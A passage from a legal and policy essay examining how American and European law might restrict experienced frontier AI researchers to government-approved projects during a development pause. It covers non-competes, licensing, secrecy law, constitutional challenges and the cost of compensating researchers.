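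Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary includes no rule about where researchers may work. They could change jobs freely during the pause, since no employer could lawfully offer them advanced development work. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. Several employees of AI companies have nevertheless endorsed it.

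In July, researchers at the leading laboratories had signed a more cautious letter. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). Some of the researchers a law would restrict may therefore want some version of it, which would make it easier to enforce.

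### A model rule

Suppose Congress barred anyone who had trained frontier models in the past 24 months from doing such work outside an approved project. The pre-training researcher from the opening example works for an approved project in San Francisco. They could immediately move to another approved project or take a job training software to read X-rays. They would have to wait two years before training frontier models at an unapproved start-up.

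The 24 months would run from the last day of frontier work, so the period would restart with each day the researcher worked in an approved project. In effect, the rule would be a two-year non-compete imposed by Congress without the researcher's agreement.

The rule would let the start-up hire a graduate with no experience to train a frontier model, but not the researcher who knew how to do it safely. Congress could close this gap by banning everyone from frontier work outside approved projects. The special rule for experienced people would then add almost nothing within the United States, because the start-up could not hire anyone to do that work. It might still be useful abroad, where Congress can restrict Americans but not the laboratories that hire them.

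Congress or the President might try to confine AI experts to approved projects through contracts, licences for companies, secrecy law or a direct ban on individuals.

### Contracts, and the limits of an executive order

The government could require approved projects to put a 24-month restriction in every researcher's contract. In California, section 16600 would void the clause, and the company would break state law by including it. The section has no exception for a clause that a federal official asked for.

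Congress could override section 16600 because it can regulate jobs at companies that do business across state lines. It could not order California to repeal the section, but under the rule of preemption, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state one. Congress would be wise to say explicitly that its statute displaces state non-compete law, because judges are reluctant to assume this in a field that states have long governed.

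If Congress had already banned the work for everyone, the clause might not conflict with Section 16600. That section protects only a "lawful" profession, trade or business, and training a frontier model at an unapproved company would no longer be lawful. The clause would then be enforceable but mostly unnecessary, because the ban would already prohibit the work.

A President who tried to require the clause by executive order would have a harder time. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson, who had written the *Pollock* opinion on the right to quit, added that a President's power is weakest when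 he acts against the will of Congress.

Opponents of an order confining AI researchers would point out that Congress kept employment contracts out of the Defense Production Act's priority power and never passed the national service law that Roosevelt wanted. The President could answer that leaving a power out of one statute doesn't forbid it everywhere, and that Congress has granted wide powers over exports and national security. That answer is reasonable if the order stops a researcher from taking a job in Beijing, but weak if it stops one from changing employers within San Francisco.

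The President has more freedom to set terms for companies that sell to the government, but that power has limits too. In 1995 President Clinton tried by executive order to stop federal contractors from permanently replacing striking workers, but a federal appeals court struck down the order the next year because it conflicted with labour law. An AI company could also avoid a non-compete requirement by giving up its government contracts.

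Even if a statute backed them, contracts would not bind every AI expert. Someone who left a laboratory last year, for example, has no reason to sign a new restriction now.

### Licences, secrecy and a direct ban

A licensing statute would avoid section 16600 because the restriction would not be in a contract. Congress could forbid companies to train frontier models without a licence and attach hiring conditions to the licence. A licensed company might have to report every departure, or get an official's consent before hiring from another licensed company, much as wartime employers needed certificates of availability. Antitrust law would not prevent Congress from imposing such a limit, though companies could not lawfully agree on one among themselves.

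Officials would have only a few companies to watch, and those companies might welcome the conditions. Axios noted that frequent departures interrupt research and leave laboratories paying repeatedly to recruit the same few people. The companies' support would also be a reason for suspicion, because established developers would have a strong incentive to ask for hiring limits that kept their staff from new competitors and to describe those limits as safety measures.

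Licences for large training runs would not cover all the important research, since many algorithmic advances need only a few chips. Secrecy law could cover some of the rest. Besides the rules on nuclear data, Scher and colleagues cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets American officials forbid inventors to disclose or even use an invention they have applied to patent. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone.

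A similar law for AI might forbid researchers to use an approved project's training methods anywhere else. They could take any job, but a researcher who could not use what they had learned there over the past two years would not be much help to a rival. The government would struggle to prove violations, as employers do with confidentiality agreements. It also could not make a method secret again once thousands of people at several companies knew it, so secrecy would work best for a new project that had controlled its information from the start.

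The President could take a first step towards confining AI experts to approved projects without a new law, because Congress has already given the executive branch power over exports. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. The controls can also affect work inside the United States, because a company needs a licence to share controlled technology with most foreign employees. But an American researcher's move from one American laboratory to another is not an export.

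A direct statutory ban would bind researchers regardless of who employed them or whether they had signed anything. It could also cover people who had left their jobs before the law passed. The closest existing model is the 30-month ban on former intelligence staff working for foreign governments. A direct ban would also be the easiest of the four to challenge in court, because it would forbid particular people from doing something that others might still be free to do.

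### The right to pursue an occupation

A researcher challenging such a law might first argue that it violates the constitutional right to choose one's work. American courts recognise this right but seldom enforce it against economic regulation.

A 1955 Supreme Court case about eyeglasses makes such a law very hard for the researcher to challenge. An Oklahoma law barred opticians from fitting or duplicating lenses without a prescription from an optometrist or ophthalmologist, which made it almost impossible for them to do business. A lower court struck the law down, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, according to the encyclopedia entry *Williamson v. Lee Optical*. Justice Douglas wrote that it was enough if a legislature might have thought the law "a rational way to correct" a problem (Open Casebook).

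By that standard, Congress would need only a plausible concern that experienced researchers outside approved projects would help a careless company build a dangerous model, not proof of that danger. Institute for Justice's *Williamson v. Lee Optical (1955)* criticizes the decision for letting judges uphold a law on "hypothetical justifications" without evidence of any real problem. The criticism is a good one, but the leniency it describes is also why the government would probably pass the test.

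The researcher's better case is *Conn v. Gabbert* (Rehnquist 1999). Prosecutors had arranged for a defence lawyer to be searched while his client was testifying before a grand jury in another room. The lawyer claimed that they had violated his right to practise his profession, and lost. Chief Justice Rehnquist accepted that people have a right to choose their field of private employment, subject to reasonable regulation, but distinguished a "brief interruption" from a complete prohibition. Two years is not brief in AI. The government would reply that the model rule is not a complete prohibition, because the researcher can do the same work in an approved project.

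That reply depends on an approved project being willing to hire the researcher. In the *Slaughter-House Cases* of 1873, New Orleans butchers challenged a statute that gave one company the exclusive right to run the city's slaughterhouses. They lost, and Justia's *Due Process of Law* cites their failed due process claim as an early example of how little the clause then limited such laws. But the statute required the company to let any butcher work on its premises for a fee. An approved AI project would turn most applicants away. If there were only one approved project, a researcher who fell out with its director could lose their occupation for two years.

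Some lawyers want judges to protect occupational freedom much more strongly. The Supreme Court has said it will recognise an unwritten right as fundamental only if it is deeply rooted in the country's history. Bernstein, quoted in Reason's *Occupational Licensing*, argues that the right to pursue an occupation free from arbitrary interference easily qualifies. Allensworth, in *The (Limited) Constitutional Right to Compete in an Occupation*, thinks the right exists but should be weaker than its advocates claim. A lot depends on whether a judge describes the right as one to earn a living, which Americans have claimed for centuries, or as one to train frontier models, which has no such history.

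The government could probably defend a general rule in court, but it could still lose a case over how it applied the rule to one person. Rehnquist cites a 1957 ruling that New Mexico could not exclude a man from the legal profession over his arrests and former membership of the Communist Party. Officials would have a similarly weak case if they kept a researcher out of every approved project for criticising the government's AI policy.

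### Fair procedure and punishment without trial

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and general manager at a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access to secret information because of his alleged links with Communists. His employer then had no use for him, and he went from earning $18,000 a year to about $4,400 as an architectural draughtsman. He never learned who had informed on him, so he could not question them.

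In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorised officials to take away someone's livelihood through a secret process. It did not decide whether such a process would be constitutional if clearly authorised, so a statute that spelled one out might survive.

The government also has a stronger precedent in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that judges should generally defer to officials who refuse one. If approved projects required clearances, *Egan* would give officials a great deal of power over researchers. Someone refused a clearance today can still work on unclassified AI, but under the model rule that person could not do frontier work inside or outside an approved project.

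Congress could easily remove much of this problem. It can pass a general law without giving everyone a hearing, but officials would have to apply the law to individuals, and some people would dispute those decisions. For example, an engineer who kept the chips running during a training run might say that they never "trained" the model. Written reasons and a prompt appeal to someone outside the project would settle most such cases. Congress could also exempt people who are refused a clearance from the ban on outside work, unless the government showed a specific danger.

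A researcher could also argue that the rule was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes named people or an identifiable group without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws. A 1959 statute made it a crime to serve on a union's executive board while a member of the Communist Party or within five years of leaving it. Archie Brown, a San Francisco dockworker and a Communist, served on the board of his union branch. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four in *United States v. Brown* (1965). The Court reasoned that Congress could forbid dangerous conduct but could not itself decide that a particular group of people would engage in it.

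The model rule is uncomfortably similar, because it bars people from a job for their past, in case they do harm in future, and nobody can undo having trained a model. The government's best answer comes from the same decision, which distinguished a law that barred employees of securities firms from also working for certain banks. That law addressed a conflict of interest that comes with the job, whoever holds it. Similarly, anyone who has trained a frontier model knows how to do it, whatever their loyalty or character.

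A law that names a person can still be constitutional. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that took control of Richard Nixon's presidential papers and no other president's, because its purpose was to preserve the papers rather than to punish him. But a law that listed 50 researchers by name and banned them from their occupation would invite much closer scrutiny than one that defined the work it covered.

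### Research and code as speech

AI researchers write code, publish papers and tell each other what to try next, and the First Amendment protects much of this. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Federal rules treated this as an export and required a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate what code does when a computer runs it, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

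The Supreme Court has since made it harder to restrict speech by calling it professional conduct. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices California required in pregnancy clinics, the Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a general category with less protection. It still allowed rules that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally.

The Court drew that line again in *Chiles v. Salazar* on 31 March 2026. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. The counsellor who challenged the ban used only conversation. By eight votes to one, the Court rejected Colorado's argument that it was merely regulating professional conduct, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026). Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*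 explains that laws that target speech for its content are presumptively unconstitutional and usually have to pass strict scrutiny. To pass, the government must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

Starting a training run on thousands of chips is conduct, even if someone had to write code first. A ban on doing it outside an approved project would apply regardless of what the researcher believed or wanted to say, so courts would probably apply a more lenient test. A ban on discussing training methods would be much harder to defend. Senior researchers are difficult to classify because much of their job is giving advice. One who only told a start-up's engineers which experiments to run could argue that their work was entirely speech, like the counsellor's.

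The government would cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) in reply. The Supreme Court allowed Congress to ban Americans from training or advising foreign terrorist groups, even on peaceful subjects such as petitioning the United Nations, because the help might free the groups' resources for violence. The case shows that a speech restriction can survive when national security is at stake. But the Court stressed that the advice went to designated foreign terrorists, who are very different from a law-abiding company in Palo Alto.

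Article VIII of the MIRI draft would raise serious problems under this case law because it covers teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin with restrictions on publication and funding. In the United States, the government has wide freedom to stop funding a kind of research, but a ban on publishing privately funded work is among the hardest laws to defend in court.

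*Chiles* may also weaken ordinary licensing. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the majority's reasoning threatens a broad range of licensing rules, according to Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *The Counselor Will See You Now—And So Will the First Amendment*. If she is right, an AI company could challenge any licence condition that limited what its researchers say. Conditions on chips and training runs would be much safer from such a challenge.

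### Whether the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A job that a researcher hopes to take but has to turn down is generally not their property, even if it pays $10 million. In *Conn*, Rehnquist described an earlier decision holding that an at-will professor had no property interest even in the job he already held.

The government's best precedent also comes from its wartime effort to move workers. In 1942 it ordered most gold mines to close, partly so that their miners would go to mine metals needed for the war. The owners sought compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court refused because the government had not taken over or used the mines. If the owner of a closed mine could not recover, a researcher waiting to start a new job would have little hope of compensation.

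If the government made AI companies share their methods with a single project, the companies would have a stronger claim to compensation than their staff. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The government might therefore owe a company billions of dollars for a training method without owing its inventors anything.

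### The European test

Researchers in Britain and most other European countries could rely on the European Convention on Human Rights. The leading case under it on bans of this kind concerned two former officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, who had become a tax inspector and a prosecutor in independent Lithuania. A Lithuanian law that took effect in 1999 removed them from those posts and barred them for ten years from many private jobs, including work in banks, communications and private security.

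In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found by five votes to two that the ban on private jobs was discriminatory and interfered disproportionately with the men's private lives. A state may demand loyalty from its own officials, but it needs a stronger reason to control whom a private company hires. The law came almost a decade after independence and banned the men from whole sectors without specifying which tasks were dangerous.

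The model rule is far narrower. It lasts two years, depends on recent experience and covers one kind of work that a government could connect to a present danger. If there were several approved projects, the rule would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. If the only approved project were run by the state, researchers would have no private employer left in their field, and *Sidabras* would be a much more serious obstacle.

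A researcher in London could win this argument and still have to wait for the law to change. British judges must interpret an Act of Parliament to fit the convention where they can. Otherwise, they may declare the two incompatible, but the Act stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it. A two-year restriction could easily expire before then.

### What it would cost to pay researchers

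A government could pay researchers even if no court required it to. That would make the rule look less like a punishment and help it pass a European court's proportionality test. Scher and colleagues also cite the American programme that recruited German rocket engineers after the Second World War as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well.

Zeki's data on ten companies covered 20,900 researchers and engineers. If the government paid each of them an assumed $500,000 for one year, the total would be $10.45 billion. But most would still be working in approved projects, which would pay them anyway. Paying only those who left would be much cheaper:

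| Who gets one year's pay | Number of people | Cost at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,900 | $10.45 billion |
| Leavers, if 20% go | 4,180 | $2.09 billion |
| Leavers, if 10% go | 2,090 | $1.05 billion |
| Leavers, if 5% go | 1,045 | $0.52 billion |

The restriction lasts two years, so paying each year's leavers for the full term would cost twice the figure in the table, or $2.09 billion at a 10% departure rate. Anyone who moved to another approved project would need no payment, which would reduce the cost further.

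The payments would also make quitting more attractive, since an exhausted engineer could spend two years at home on full pay. If that doubled the number of people who left, it would double the cost. Paying half, the minimum Germany requires for people under a non-compete, would halve the cost and make quitting less tempting. The government could instead deduct whatever a researcher earned elsewhere, but then some people would not take another job.

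Paying only people who choose to leave would also be enough only if approved projects kept everyone who wanted to stay. Suppose the government approved a single project with 5,000 jobs, roughly the number of technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate work at the top AI companies. The other 15,900 people in Zeki's data would lose their places without choosing to leave. Paying them would cost $7.95 billion a year, though many have probably never trained a frontier model and would be free to work elsewhere.

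Some researchers also earn far more than the $500,000 average. If just 100 people earned $50 million a year each, replacing their pay would add about $5 billion a year to the cost. Capping the payments would be more sensible, since a researcher with that income does not need public money to get through two years.

The people whose moves matter most may be few enough for the government to pay generously. *If Anyone Builds It* cites an estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Even if all of them left at once, paying them $10 million each per year would cost less than $1.5 billion annually. Officials would have to identify them, but Congress should not list their names in the statute.
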